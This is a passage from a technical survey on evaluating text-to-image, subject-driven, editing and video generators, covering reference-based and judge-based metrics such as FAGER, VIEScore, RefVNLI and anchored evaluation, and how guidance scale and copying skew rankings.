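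The choice of judge mattered even more than the reference images. GPT-4o mini reached only 0.35 with the images, less than GPT-4o without them. GPT-4o mini did much better in *KITTEN*, perhaps partly because the generators there produced images ranging from poor guesses to near copies of the real thing, which made the generators easier to rank. Huang and colleagues also looked at 50 cases in which GPT-4o and people disagreed about a concept. More than half involved feature details, which are often the only difference between one palace or breed and another.

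Newer judges seem to do better, at least on simple questions. *MDMR-Bench* (2026), which tests generators that combine several supplied pictures, compared judges with the majority of five people on 5,924 yes-or-no decisions. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Doubao 1.8 each agreed with the majority about 85% of the time.

The four questions in *T2I-FactualBench* don't specify which features of a reference photograph matter. If the photograph shows a red Tesla Model 3, a blue one is just as correct because paint colour doesn't define the model, whereas a national flag must have the right colours. The GPT-4o prompt refers to "natural or expected" colours, so GPT-4o has to determine for each concept whether colour matters.

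### Turning a photograph into questions

*FAGER* (Lim, Ham and colleagues, 2026) makes that separation its own step. It defines a fact as something that visual evidence can settle, with the help of reliable sources if necessary. For "a water molecule", the facts are the two hydrogen atoms, the single oxygen atom and the bent shape. Red oxygen is only a chemistry textbook convention, so a picture with blue oxygen is not wrong.

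The facts an image must get right also depend on the prompt. An image for "three French bulldogs" must show the features of the breed, which "three dogs" doesn't require. The Statue of Liberty is green today, but an image for "the Statue of Liberty in 1890" should show it as copper-brown, because the metal had not yet weathered.

Suppose the prompt is "Photo of Bandinelli Palace" and the reference photograph shows a three-storey stone front with carved window frames, a white van and wet pavement. FAGER would proceed like this:

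1. GPT-5.4 mini, a language model, lists the visible facts that the prompt implies, using only what it learned in training. It might propose a Renaissance front.
2. Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, lists what the photograph shows, including the van and the wet pavement.
3. GPT-5.4 mini compares the two lists. It should add the carved frames, because they help to identify the building, and drop the van and the pavement as incidental.
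4. GPT-5.4 mini turns each remaining fact into a question whose correct answer is "yes". The wording keeps the questions independent where possible. "Is the main object on the table?" is better than "Is the apple on the table?", because doubt about the apple would then cost points only once.
5. Qwen3-VL-8B answers the questions from the generated image alone. "Yes" counts 1, "no" counts 0 and "unknown" counts 0.5, and the score is the average.

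An image that gets 16 answers of "yes", two of "unknown" and two of "no" scores 0.85. The questions start with the main subject and scene, then move on to major parts and fine details. If an image scores below 20 out of 100 on the first group of questions, the evaluation stops.

The judge in step 5 never gets the photograph, so it can't mark a picture down for lacking a van. Step 3 is the weak point because a single photograph doesn't show whether a banner on the wall is permanent, so the language model has to decide from general knowledge. If it wrongly drops an identifying feature, no later step can restore it.

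### How FAGER performed

Few raters can judge whether a picture of a molecule is accurate, so Lim and colleagues tested FAGER mainly by comparing real images with generated ones. For each of 378 prompts, a score passes if it is at least as high for the real image as for the generated one. The science and history prompts come from I-HallA, an earlier question-based test by Lim, Choi and Shim (*Evaluating Image Hallucination in Text-to-Image Generation with Question-Answering*). FineGRAIN, in the table, is a question-based score that checks for 27 kinds of failure.

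| Prompts | VQAScore | FineGRAIN | FAGER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science (99) | 37% | 56% | 73% |
| History (99) | 53% | 72% | 83% |
| Products (50) | 38% | 68% | 82% |
| Culture (30) | 47% | 83% | 97% |
| Single concepts from *T2I-FactualBench* (100) | 37% | 76% | 87% |

VQAScore rated the generated image above the real one for most of the prompts on science, products and single concepts. CLIP similarity had the same fault with flutes.

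However, the comparison favours FAGER because it counts ties as passes, on the grounds that a generated image may also be correct. A score that gave every image the same number would therefore pass every time. FAGER averages a limited number of answers and can easily give both images 1.00, as it did for a school bus's stop sign, while VQAScore is a probability and will rarely tie. The published percentages don't separate wins from ties.

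The test can also favor the photograph. The culture set has one reference image per prompt, so the image used to help write the questions was apparently also scored with them. FAGER's best result, 97%, is on this set. Still, in one case a photograph of Berlin's Alexanderplatz station scored 0.75 and a generated image 1.00, because the photograph didn't show the station's name clearly.

A small human check has the same two problems, because it used the same rule for ties and its 20 image pairs came from the product and culture sets. FAGER agreed with people on 8 of 10 product pairs, compared with 4 for FineGRAIN, and on 9 of 10 culture pairs, one more than FineGRAIN.

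FAGER can also write instructions for correcting an image. After one round of corrections, the FAGER score for FLUX.1-dev images on the culture prompts rose from 60.2 to 89.4. But FAGER's questions both guided the corrections and measured the result, so part of the gain may come from fitting the images to the questions. Averaged over all five sets, CLIPScore went from 30.92 to 30.78 and LPIPS distance to the real images from 0.741 to 0.737, so if the corrections did fix facts, neither score reflected it.

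### Relying on what the judge already knows

A reference photograph seems unnecessary for checking some ordinary facts, such as that a metal ball placed in water should lie at the bottom. *Align Beyond Prompts* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,060 prompts that imply such facts without stating them, covering physics, chemistry, animals, plants, people and general facts. Its score, ABPScore, uses no reference images. GPT-4o lists the facts that a prompt implies, about nine on average, and checks the picture for each. As in TIFA, the score is the share of answers that match the expected ones.

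ABPScore had a Spearman correlation of 0.43 with human ratings, compared with 0.11 for CLIPScore and 0.19 for the best of the other existing scores. The raters agreed fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75), but only after the researchers removed ratings that differed by more than two points on a five-point scale.

If GPT-4o gets a fact wrong when it writes the list, it will probably repeat the mistake when it checks the picture. A judge that has learned only that the Statue of Liberty is green would mark a correct 1890 picture wrong and pass a green one. One of the benchmark's examples is close to a common misconception. For "a chameleon camouflaged on a red leaf", the expected fact is that the animal's skin is red, which the word "camouflaged" justifies. But chameleons change colour largely to signal to one another and to control their temperature, and most can't match every surface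 they sit on. If the prompt were "a chameleon on a red leaf", a judge that followed the popular belief would reject a correct picture of a green one.

A judge can also make the same errors as the generator. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o score eight image generators, including its own, which it ranked highest, with 0.82. People also ranked that generator highest, at 4.01 out of 5, so using GPT-4o as the judge doesn't seem to have changed the winner. The overlap could still hide mistakes in single images if the generator and the judge learned the same false fact.

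The researchers also had GPT-4o add the implied facts to the prompts, which raised ABPScore by about 43% on 200 difficult prompts. Those prompts were chosen for their low scores, so generating new images from the unchanged prompts would probably have raised the scores somewhat too. GPT-4o supplied both the added facts and the questions.

### Giving the judge the facts in writing

The facts can also go to the judge in writing. *KnowVis* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attaches a short explanation to each question, with the criteria for judging it and, where necessary, a pointer to the relevant part of the image or a reference cue. For "a convex lens converges parallel light rays", the explanation could state that the rays should meet at a point on the far side of the lens. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compares the picture with the stated rule and doesn't have to remember it.

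KnowVis separates required facts from optional ones. In the part of the benchmark that tests one piece of knowledge at a time, an image must pass every required question:

S = r₁ × r₂ × … × r_N, where each r is 0 or 1

One failure therefore gives a score of 0, while FAGER's average would still be high. *VIF-Bench* (2026), another test for generators that combine supplied pictures, instead caps the score for certain errors, however good the rest of the image is. For open-ended prompts, KnowVis averages the scores on the required questions and scores correct optional details separately, so an image that omits an optional detail loses richness but not correctness.

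On 480 images, Gemini's answers matched people's on 94.5% of the questions and 88.1% of the complete verdicts. But most answers were passes, as in *UniGenBench++*, and the published error rates imply that a judge that always answered "pass" would have been right about 79% of the time. Removing the explanations, the pointers or the information about the subject area lowered Gemini's accuracy, but even with the explanations it missed 20% of the errors that people found.

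## Generating a supplied subject, where the reference is also the input

Someone who wants a picture of their own backpack on a beach can't get it from a prompt alone, because "a red backpack" leaves out the badge, the straps and the scuff marks. Subject-driven generators therefore take one or more photographs of the subject along with the prompt. Those photographs are the obvious references for checking the result, but because they are also the generator's input, it can raise its image-image score by reproducing them. KITTEN avoided this by using different photographs for generation and judging, which most tests of subject-driven generation don't do.

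### The DreamBooth protocol

The usual test comes from DreamBooth, a method that fine-tunes an image generator on a few photographs of a subject. Its test set, often called DreamBench, has 30 subjects with four to seven photographs each. Li, Li and Hoi (2023) describe and follow this protocol in *BLIP-Diffusion*. They generated four images per prompt, 3,000 in all, which works out to 25 prompts per subject.

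The protocol reports CLIP-T, CLIP-I and DINO similarity, using the original DINO. Each subject has several photographs, so CLIP-I and DINO scores are averages of the cosine similarity over every pair of generated image and photograph. Researchers usually trust DINO more than CLIP-I for this task because DINO is more sensitive to differences between two things of the same kind, such as two red backpacks.

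### Copying the photograph or ignoring it

Li and colleagues point out that two useless generators do well on parts of this test. One returns a supplied photograph unchanged, which gives high DINO and CLIP-I scores but a low CLIP-T score. The other is an ordinary text-to-image model that doesn't use the photographs. It gets a high CLIP-T score but generates a different backpack from the one in the photographs.

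With a single reference photograph, an exact copy of it has a DINO similarity of 1. With several photographs, copying one gives a smaller advantage. For example, if there are five photographs of the backpack and any two have a cosine similarity of 0.7, a copy of one averages (1 + 4 × 0.7) / 5 = 0.76. A flawless new picture that is as similar to the photographs as they are to one another averages 0.70.

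Duan, Ding and colleagues (2024) came close to building both useless generators while testing parts of their own, *EZIGen*. It adds the subject's appearance to an image that Stable Diffusion is generating from a prompt, and they varied when and how often it does so.

| Version | CLIP-T | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.327 | 0.362 |
| Subject's appearance added at every step | 0.286 | 0.762 |
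| Prompt first, then the subject's appearance | 0.321 | 0.560 |
| The same, with the second stage repeated | 0.316 | 0.718 |

The version with the highest DINO score showed severe copying, and the one with the highest CLIP-T score had no information about the subject. The paper recommends the last version. In *KITTEN*, Instruct-Imagen showed the same trade-off between faithfulness and following instructions.

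A change that makes a generator worse can therefore improve two of its three scores. When Li and colleagues stopped training the network in their model that processes the prompt, DINO rose from 0.566 to 0.568 and CLIP-I from 0.773 to 0.782. But the model had started copying its input instead of following the prompt, and CLIP-T fell from 0.299 to 0.288.

Li and colleagues advise reading the three scores together, which catches both useless generators but not one that cuts the backpack out of its photograph and pastes it onto a beach. That picture contains the right backpack and everything in the prompt, so all three scores should be high even if the backpack floats above the sand. Zheng, Misraa and colleagues (2026), in *Squeezing Capacity from Multimodal Large Language Models for Subject-driven Generation*, report that the recent generator USO sometimes pastes subjects in this way. USO had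 the highest CLIP-T score of the generators they compared, and its DINO score was within 0.006 of the best.

The scores also do not carry over well from one paper to another. OminiControl, another subject-driven generator, has a DINO score of 0.703 in *EZIGen* and 0.599 in Zheng and colleagues' comparison, although both used DreamBench. Different versions or settings may explain the gap, which is several times larger than the differences that papers use to claim an improvement.

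### CLIP-I and DINO against human ratings

CLIP-I can also favor a picture that misses the subject's details. Duan and colleagues explain that it mostly measures a picture's overall content, so any red backpack that fills much of the frame can score well. In their example, they gave plain Stable Diffusion 2.1 a detailed description of a backpack but no photograph. Its picture got a higher CLIP-I score than EZIGen's, although only EZIGen's preserved the details of the real backpack. DINO gave EZIGen's picture the higher score. This is one example, chosen by researchers who report DINO as their main subject score, but it fits what is known about CLIP's embeddings. In another illustration, they changed only the subject's texture and kept the pose, size and background fixed. DINO's score changed a lot and CLIP-I's hardly at all.

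*VIEScore* (Ku, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) offers broader evidence. It uses existing ratings from ImagenHub, where three people rated how well each picture met the request, including both the prompt and the subject. The table gives Spearman correlations with those ratings. The GPT-4o column is for the paper's own method, which asks a vision-language model for scores.

| Task | Between raters | DINO | CLIP-I | GPT-4o |
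|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw one supplied subject | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Put a supplied subject into an existing picture | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Draw two supplied subjects together | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

DINO does nearly as well as a human rater on the simplest task but is almost useless on the hardest. Each comparison involves only one subject, so DINO cannot check that both subjects are present and distinct. The human ratings also cover the prompt, which neither DINO nor CLIP-I uses.

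The correlations vary as much between generators as between tasks. On the single-subject task, DINO's correlation with human judgments was 0.65 for pictures from Textual Inversion, 0.47 for BLIP-Diffusion, 0.42 for DreamBooth and 0.23 for a lighter version of DreamBooth. CLIP-I's ranged from 0.58 for Textual Inversion down to 0.13 for DreamBooth. The correlations may be higher for Textual Inversion because its pictures differ more in how well they capture the subject, which makes them easier to rank. A correlation measured on one generator's pictures is a poor guide to how well the score will do on another's.

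VIEScore deals with the two useless generators through its arithmetic. The model gives each picture two scores out of 10 for meeting the request (following the prompt, and resembling the subject) and two for quality (naturalness, and freedom from visible defects). The total uses only the lower score of each pair:

O = √( min(α₁, α₂) × min(β₁, β₂) )

Suppose three pictures all get 9 for both kinds of quality. An unchanged copy of the reference might get 2 for the prompt and 10 for resemblance, and a picture that ignores the subject might get 10 and 2. Both end up with √(2 × 9) = 4.2, while a picture with 7 for each gets √(7 × 9) = 7.9. Averaging the prompt and resemblance scores, instead of taking the lower one, would have given 6, 6 and 7, which are much closer together.

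### Testing on views the generator never saw

None of this changes the reference, which is still a photograph the generator was given. *Beyond Copy-Paste* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a held-out reference. The paper studies generators that make short videos of a supplied subject. Researchers normally test these as in DreamBooth, by comparing the frames with the supplied photographs. The paper's alternative, anchored evaluation, steers the generator towards a real view of the subject that it wasn't given and compares the result with that view. It has two tests, called probes.

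The viewpoint probe uses 100 scanned objects whose exact shape is known. For each object:

1. A program takes a picture of the object from one side and places its pixels in three-dimensional space.
2. It then renders those pixels along a camera path of 49 frames towards a new viewpoint, 35 to 50 degrees round the object and 15 to 25 degrees up or down. Surfaces that the starting picture didn't show become holes, which can cover up to 65% of a frame.
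3. The video generator fills the holes. At each denoising step, the program puts the known pixels back into the generator's picture, almost at full strength.
4. The generator also gets three reference pictures of the object from other angles, none of them on the camera path, and has to work out from these what the hidden surfaces look like.

The other probe, called degradation–recovery, uses 100 products from Amazon listings, each with photographs and a demonstration video, such as a backpack being opened. The researchers bury the video in noise:

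noisy video = (1 − σ) × real video + σ × noise

With σ = 0.972, the real video makes up under 3% of the mixture. That is enough to determine roughly what happens but not what the product looks like. The generator removes the noise using the listing's photographs as references. The photographs show the same product in another place, under other lighting and often in another state, so pasting them in doesn't work.

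In both probes, the score is the average of two cosine similarities to the real frames, one computed with DINOv2 and the other with GME, an embedding model built for searching images and text together.

The researchers ran every probe a second time with references taken from the real target. A generator that copies well should gain a lot from this, because the answer is now among its inputs. They call the difference between the two runs the copying gain. Since nothing else changes, it isolates the effect of seeing the answer.

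### Seven video generators in a different order

The table gives results for seven open generators. The number in each generator's name is its size in billions of parameters, and the copying gain is averaged over the two probes.

| Generator | Conventional score | Viewpoint, held-out | Viewpoint, given the answer | Recovery, held-out | Recovery, given the answer | Copying gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
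| VACE-14B | 0.739 | 0.816 | 0.865 | 0.762 | 0.920 | 0.104 |
| SkyReels-A2-14B | 0.728 | 0.819 | 0.846 | 0.722 | 0.867 | 0.086 |
| Kaleido-14B | 0.694 | 0.805 | 0.849 | 0.739 | 0.827 | 0.066 |
| Phantom-1.3B | 0.685 | 0.846 | 0.860 | 0.764 | 0.879 | 0.065 |
| VACE-1.3B | 0.666 | 0.821 | 0.858 | 0.720 | 0.812 | 0.065 |
| MAGREF-14B | 0.644 | 0.806 | 0.813 | 0.745 | 0.862 | 0.062 |
| Phantom-14B | 0.633 | 0.849 | 0.858 | 0.784 | 0.881 | 0.053 |

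On the conventional score, VACE-14B ranks first and Phantom-14B last. On both probes with held-out references, Phantom-14B ranks first and the much smaller Phantom-1.3B second. VACE-14B leads both probes only when the reference used for scoring is also its input.

The conventional score has a Pearson correlation of 0.91 with the copying gain. VACE-14B and SkyReels-A2 have by far the largest gains, but the correlation is still about 0.8 without them, based on the rounded figures in the table. The conventional score has a Spearman correlation of about −0.3 with the average of the two held-out scores. Seven generators are too few to establish that this correlation is negative, but there is no evidence here that a high conventional score means a generator can show its subject from a new angle. NexusScore, from another benchmark that lets generators produce whatever they like, showed the same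 pattern, with Spearman correlations of 0.85 with the copying gain and −0.27 with the held-out scores.

Wang and colleagues then collected 2,000 human comparisons of video pairs, 400 for the conventional test and 400 for each version of the two probes. They used the votes to rank the generators and compared this ranking with the ranking by score.

| Test | Spearman correlation with people | Pearson correlation with people |
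|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.14 | −0.12 |
| Viewpoint, held-out references | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Viewpoint, given the answer | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Recovery, held-out references | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Recovery, given the answer | 0.85 | 0.81 |

Part of the contrast comes from what the raters were asked to do. For the probes, they saw the real target video and judged which output preserved the subject better, which is close to what the score measures. For the conventional test, they judged overall video quality as well as the subject, and were told to prefer fewer copying artefacts when two videos were otherwise comparable. A score that rewards copying and doesn't measure video quality was bound to do worse under those instructions. Each pair of generators also received only about 19 votes. A fairer comparison would have asked the same question about all the videos, but that seems unlikely to close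 the gap between 0.14 and 0.82.

How Wang and colleagues built the probes seems to matter less. The generators ranked in the same order at three steering strengths in the viewpoint probe, and in nearly the same order at three noise levels in the recovery probe. The order became less stable at σ = 0.979, where almost nothing of the real video was left. Replacing the two embedding models with CLIP gave a similar order.

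The probes also show that copying is sometimes the right thing to do. Phantom-14B kept generating new views even when its references included the target view, which is why VACE-14B overtook it. But copying didn't guarantee consistency. With the final view among its references, SkyReels-A2 scored 0.845 early on the camera path, 0.823 in the middle and 0.870 at the end, so the object drifted until the camera reached the view that the generator could copy. None of the seven generators both copied when the references matched the target and generalised when they didn't.

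Wang and colleagues think the cause is probably the training data. Phantom learned from references and targets taken from different videos of the same subject, while VACE and SkyReels-A2 learned from references cut out of the target video itself, where copying nearly always works. The generators also differ in design, so the comparison can't establish that the training data is the cause.

Exact anchored evaluation needs access to the denoising steps, which companies with closed models don't provide. The researchers tried an approximation on 30 objects, in which they gave the generators the video with its holes and asked them to fill the holes in. Kling O3 scored 0.849 and Seedance 2.0 scored 0.836, against 0.799 for VACE-14B. The researchers expect the principle to work for still images and editing, but have not tested it on either.

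### Judging the subject and the prompt together

For still images, one approach is to train a judge to recognize which changes mean the subject is no longer the same. A backpack seen from behind or in the shade is still the same backpack, but one with a different badge is not. For *RefVNLI*, Slobodkin, Taitelbaum and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned PaliGemma, a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, on 1.2 million examples. Each has a reference image, a prompt and a target image, with one label for whether the target fits the prompt and another for whether it shows the same subject as the reference.

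Most of the training examples come from videos. Two frames of one dog in a scene form a matching pair, which teaches the model that pose, lighting and background can change. Frames of two different dogs form a mismatched pair. Other mismatched pairs, meant to make the model sensitive to details, were made by hiding 30% to 50% of a subject, having a program repaint the hidden part five times, and keeping the version that differed most from the original. For the prompts, a language model described each target image and then changed a single detail to make a wrong description.

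RefVNLI scores whether an image matches the prompt and then whether it matches the reference subject, in a single run. A version trained only on the subject question was 14.8 points worse than the one trained on both at recognising whether pictures showed the same person.

The table compares how well four scores judge whether a picture shows the right subject. Each number is the percentage of the time that the score ranks a picture people accepted above one they rejected, so 50 is chance. The GPT-4o figures use the instructions from DreamBench++, a benchmark with human ratings of 8,190 pictures.

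| Score | Animals | People | Objects | Two subjects | Landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 80.1 | 78.0 | 77.3 | 50.0 | 85.4 |
| CLIP-I | 72.4 | 87.7 | 76.4 | 52.6 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4o | 74.5 | 84.1 | 79.4 | 54.3 | 89.9 |
| RefVNLI | 79.4 | 86.0 | 85.7 | 62.7 | 82.2 |

RefVNLI is clearly better for objects and never far behind for animals or people. The landmark pictures, which come from *KITTEN*, are its weak spot. Its training data contained no landmarks, and it may be too strict about small differences in an elaborate building. With two subjects, DINO is exactly at chance and RefVNLI not very far above it. (Slobodkin and colleagues themselves relabelled many of the pictures in that set, because the original ratings did not separate the subject from the prompt.)

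An unchanged copy of the reference should fail RefVNLI's question about the prompt, and a picture of a different backpack should fail its question about the subject. A cut-out of the backpack pasted onto the right beach would presumably pass both, since neither question is about whether the picture looks natural or the pose is new. The researchers also report that RefVNLI has trouble when the reference and the picture differ in style, or when the prompt changes the subject, as in "this backpack, but blue".

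### Measuring how often the pose is copied

Zheng and colleagues directly measure how often generated pictures copy the subject's pose from the reference. A separate model, Orient Anything, estimates which way the subject faces in both the reference and the generated picture, as one angle around the subject and one above or below it. A generated picture counts as a near copy if both angles differ from the reference's by less than a threshold. They average the share of near copies over thresholds of 5, 10, 15 and 20 degrees.

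| Generator | Average turn around the subject | Share of near copies | DINO on DreamBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues' generator | 25.7° | 0.349 | 0.748 |
| DreamO | 22.1° | 0.372 | 0.754 |
| USO | 20.8° | 0.401 | 0.748 |
| Qwen-Image | 17.6° | 0.460 | 0.732 |
| OmniGen2 | 22.6° | 0.486 | 0.732 |

The first and third generators have the same DINO score, but USO copied the pose more often. The two generators with the lowest DINO scores copied it most, while *Beyond Copy-Paste* would lead us to expect the opposite. With only five generators, this table can show at most that a DINO score, whether high or low, doesn't reliably indicate a copied pose.

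Many prompts don't call for a changed pose, so changing it isn't always an improvement. A generator can also score highly on this measure by ignoring the photograph and drawing some other backpack at a random angle, so the measure is useful only alongside a score for how well the subject matches the photograph. It suits rigid objects better than animals, which can change posture a great deal while facing the same way.

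### Several supplied pictures

A generator can make more kinds of mistakes when a request has several references, such as "put the person in picture 1 into the coat in picture 2". *MDMR-Bench* contains 2,390 such requests and scores the results with a checklist instead of a single similarity score. Gemini 3 Pro writes yes-or-no questions for each request and answers them from the generated picture. The questions cover five aspects: whether the picture follows the instruction, keeps the details of the references, combines them plausibly, avoids changes that nobody asked for, and looks good. In each aspect, half the weight goes to questions about the whole request and half to questions about small details, such as the texture of a coat.

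The aspect for unrequested changes, called minimality, shows why the five need to stay separate.

| Generator | Follows the instruction | Keeps reference details | Minimality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 90.1 | 87.4 | 84.5 | 88.8 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 91.2 | 84.6 | 80.4 | 85.1 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 90.3 | 72.1 | 56.8 | 77.5 |
| BAGEL | 37.3 | 40.7 | 58.1 | 41.9 |

GPT-Image-1.5 follows instructions as well as the two best generators but alters things it should have left alone. BAGEL, an open model, scores slightly higher on minimality but fails most of the instructions, and a model can easily avoid unrequested changes by changing very little. The ranking may favor Nano Banana Pro and GPT-Image-1.5, which generated 29% of the reference pictures and might handle their own kind of picture better.

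### Editing a picture

In image editing, the user wants most of the input image copied. If the instruction is "replace the terrier with a cat", the sofa, the window and the lamp should stay exactly as they were. Researchers usually check this by measuring similarity to the input, so an editor that changes nothing gets a perfect score.

Similarity to the original is therefore a poor guide to whether an edit is good. Ku and colleagues compared LPIPS (with its sign reversed, so that higher means more similar) with people's ratings of how well the result met the request. The Spearman correlation was 0.10 for edits from a written instruction and −0.10 for edits confined to a marked area. GPT-4o reached 0.41 and 0.54 on the same tasks, about the same as the correlation between human raters.

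Some early editing benchmarks supply a finished edit as the reference. This is better in principle than using the input, but, as *MDMR-Bench* notes, an instruction often has more than one correct result, and when the edit is small, the unedited input is still very close to the reference. If the instruction is to replace a terrier with a cat, an editor that leaves the terrier in place could get a higher PSNR than one that draws the cat perfectly but shifts the whole picture slightly.

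Newer methods score the change and the preservation separately. In VIEScore, a judge rates how well the editor carried out the instruction and how well it avoided changing anything else. The judge's prompt includes a warning that the two pictures may look identical because the edit failed. The total is the lower of the two scores, so an untouched original with 0 for the edit and 10 for preservation gets 0. An entirely new picture of a cat might score 10 and 0, which also gives a total of 0.

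When the area to be edited is known, a score can cover just that area. For the task of swapping a supplied subject into an existing picture, Duan and colleagues cut out the new subject and compare only that part with the reference, so the background can't raise the score. EZIGen copies the background back from the original after every round of editing, which leaves little to measure outside the marked area. Its subject score was only slightly above that of the next best editor, MimicBrush (0.650 against 0.642), but people chose its pictures as the best overall 32% of the time, against 19% for MimicBrush. The larger gap in people's choices may come from how well the new subject fits its surroundings, which a score for the cut-out doesn't measure.

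Separate scores still depend on the judge noticing the edit. Ku and colleagues found that the vision-language models of the time, including GPT-4o, often missed small changes of colour or texture and treated a successful edit as an unchanged picture. Such a judge gives a careful editor the same low score as one that did nothing. Newer models probably miss less, but an easy way to check is to add the untouched originals to the test as if they came from another editor and see where they rank.

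## How the choice of reference changes which model looks better

Changing the reference can reverse a ranking, as it did for Phantom-14B among the video generators and for Juggernaut v9 and Stable Diffusion XL in *Image Regeneration*. In other cases it only narrows a lead, and sometimes the original lead was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

### Turning up the guidance

One generator at two settings is enough to show a reversal. Most diffusion models use classifier-free guidance, in which the network predicts the noise in the picture twice at each step, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt. The generator then uses

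ε̃ = ε_empty + ω (ε_prompt − ε_empty)

where ω is the guidance scale. Suppose one entry of the prediction is 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it. At ω = 1 the generator uses 0.30, the network's actual estimate for this prompt. At ω = 5.5 it uses 0.75, and at ω = 15 it uses 1.70, far outside both predictions. Whatever difference the prompt makes, guidance exaggerates it, which is why prompt scores tend to rise.

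The same exaggeration moves the images away from real ones. Let p(x) be the probability of a picture x without any prompt, and p(c | x) the probability that somebody would caption it with the words c. Real photographs with that caption turn up in proportion to p(x) × p(c | x). Guidance aims, roughly, at

p(x) × p(c | x)^ω

Suppose a photograph of a dog in the middle of a sofa and one of a dog half hidden under a blanket are equally common, but the first is three times as likely to have the caption "a dog on a sofa". Among real photographs with that caption, the first is then three times as common. Among images generated at a guidance scale of ω = 5.5, it would be 3^5.5, or about 420, times as common, though real generators follow this formula only approximately.

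*Guidance Matters* (2026) measured how the guidance scale affects prompt matching and diversity in Stable Diffusion XL. On one benchmark, raising the scale from 5.5 to 10 increased the prompt-matching score from 0.564 to 0.594 and lowered the diversity score from 0.440 to 0.404. On COCO captions, raising it from 5.5 to 10.8 worsened FID, which compares the images with photographs, from 13.56 to 14.21, but improved HPS v2 from 28.73 to 29.22. The two metrics therefore rank these settings in opposite order. FID didn't change steadily with the scale (it was 16.07 at 9.0), possibly because the runs used different sampling methods.

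HPS v2, like PickScore, learned from people's choices between generated images, and ImageReward learned from people's rankings of them. These scores contain information about the prompt. In the comparison by Kasaei and colleagues, ImageReward correlated best with human ratings for shape (0.52) and texture (0.73), while the correlation for a predictor of attractiveness alone never got above 0.20. But people also tend to like bright colours, and strong guidance makes colours more saturated.

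*Guidance Matters* changed only the saturation of 20 real COCO photographs, leaving their content the same. HPS v2 rose significantly with saturation for 14 of them, and so did ImageReward. The paper also lists PickScore among the scores that favour strong guidance, but when it varied the guidance scale from 5.5 to 20, PickScore and the attractiveness predictor were the exceptions.

The bias matters most for papers that propose a replacement for ordinary guidance, because the new method may score higher only by pushing harder toward the prompt. To check for this, *Guidance Matters* splits a method's change to the noise prediction into a part along ε_prompt − ε_empty and a part at right angles to it. The method's effective scale is the length of the first part divided by the length of ε_prompt − ε_empty. The table shows how often each method had a higher HPS v2 than ordinary guidance on 3,200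 prompts, with ordinary guidance run first at the usual scale of 5.5 and then at the method's effective scale.

| Method | Effective scale | Wins against scale 5.5 | Wins against effective scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Sampling | 12.4 | 91% | 72% |
| CFG++ | 9.1 | 83% | 66% |
| SAG | 7.4 | 80% | 64% |
| TDG | 8.3 | 67% | 47% |

TDG is a decoy that the researchers designed to win on preference scores without being a real improvement. It adds a weakened prompt with half of its tokens blanked out. Against the stronger baseline, its lead disappeared and the other three leads shrank. Averaged over five scores, only Z-Sampling stayed clearly above 50%, at 62%. With the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5, the three methods tested had no average lead to begin with.

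GenEval scores also rose with guidance. Stable Diffusion XL's score went from 55.8% at a guidance scale of 5.5 to 59.6% at 14.1. This 3.8-point gain is larger than many that papers report for new models.

### Newer generators as sources of training images

If generators were getting closer to real photographs, their images should also become better for training other networks. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Pretty Isn't Useful* with 13 open generators released from 2022 to 2025. Each generator made 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes, given only the class name. The researchers then trained a new classifier on each generator's 100,000 images and tested it on real photographs. As a check, the last column of the table shows results on new images from the same generator.

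| Source of the training images | Released | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on the generator's own images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | | 73.0% | |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | 30.5% | 83.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

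As training material, the oldest generator did best and the newest did worst. Accuracy declined unevenly in between, and versions that speed up generation by using only a few steps did badly whatever their age (SDXL Turbo, from 2023, reached 10.3%). Still, the reversal between the oldest and newest is far too large to be noise. In GenEval's human check, people accepted more than twice as many of Qwen-Image's pictures as of Stable Diffusion 2.1's, but training on Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures gave 30.5% accuracy, three times the result for Qwen-Image.

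The last column shows that a classifier trained on Qwen-Image's pictures does learn to tell the classes apart, since it labels new Qwen-Image pictures almost perfectly. A classifier trained on real photographs also labels generated pictures fairly well, so most individual images show the right object and the problem is mainly in the set as a whole.

Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured coverage and density to see how the generated set differed from the real one. Density counts how many generated images fall close to real ones. Many of the worst sources had high density and low coverage, so their images clustered around a few kinds of photograph and missed the rest. In the samples, newer generators tended to put the object in the centre in front of a plain or blurred background, which might be what somebody illustrating a catalogue wants.

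Texture is a second cause. One classifier received only depth maps, which show shapes without texture, and another received only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which show texture but are too small to show whole shapes. The shortfall against real training data was consistently smaller for the depth maps. Some of the lost detail comes from the autoencoder, which compresses images before the denoising starts. When the researchers passed real photographs through an autoencoder and trained on the result, accuracy fell only from 73.0% to about 70%. When they kept only the finest detail, it fell from 51.6% to about 37.5%. But the autoencoders of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX gave nearly the same figures, so this step cannot explain why the newer generators do worse.

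The prompt also changes the result. In a second run, a language model described each real photograph in two or three sentences, and the generators drew from those descriptions. Coverage rose a great deal, most of all for the newer generators that had done badly, but the shortfall in texture hardly changed. These generators can draw a varied set of goldfish if the prompts ask for one, but they draw much the same picture every time when given only the word "goldfish". This run is a best case, since anyone who has the photographs to describe could train on them directly.

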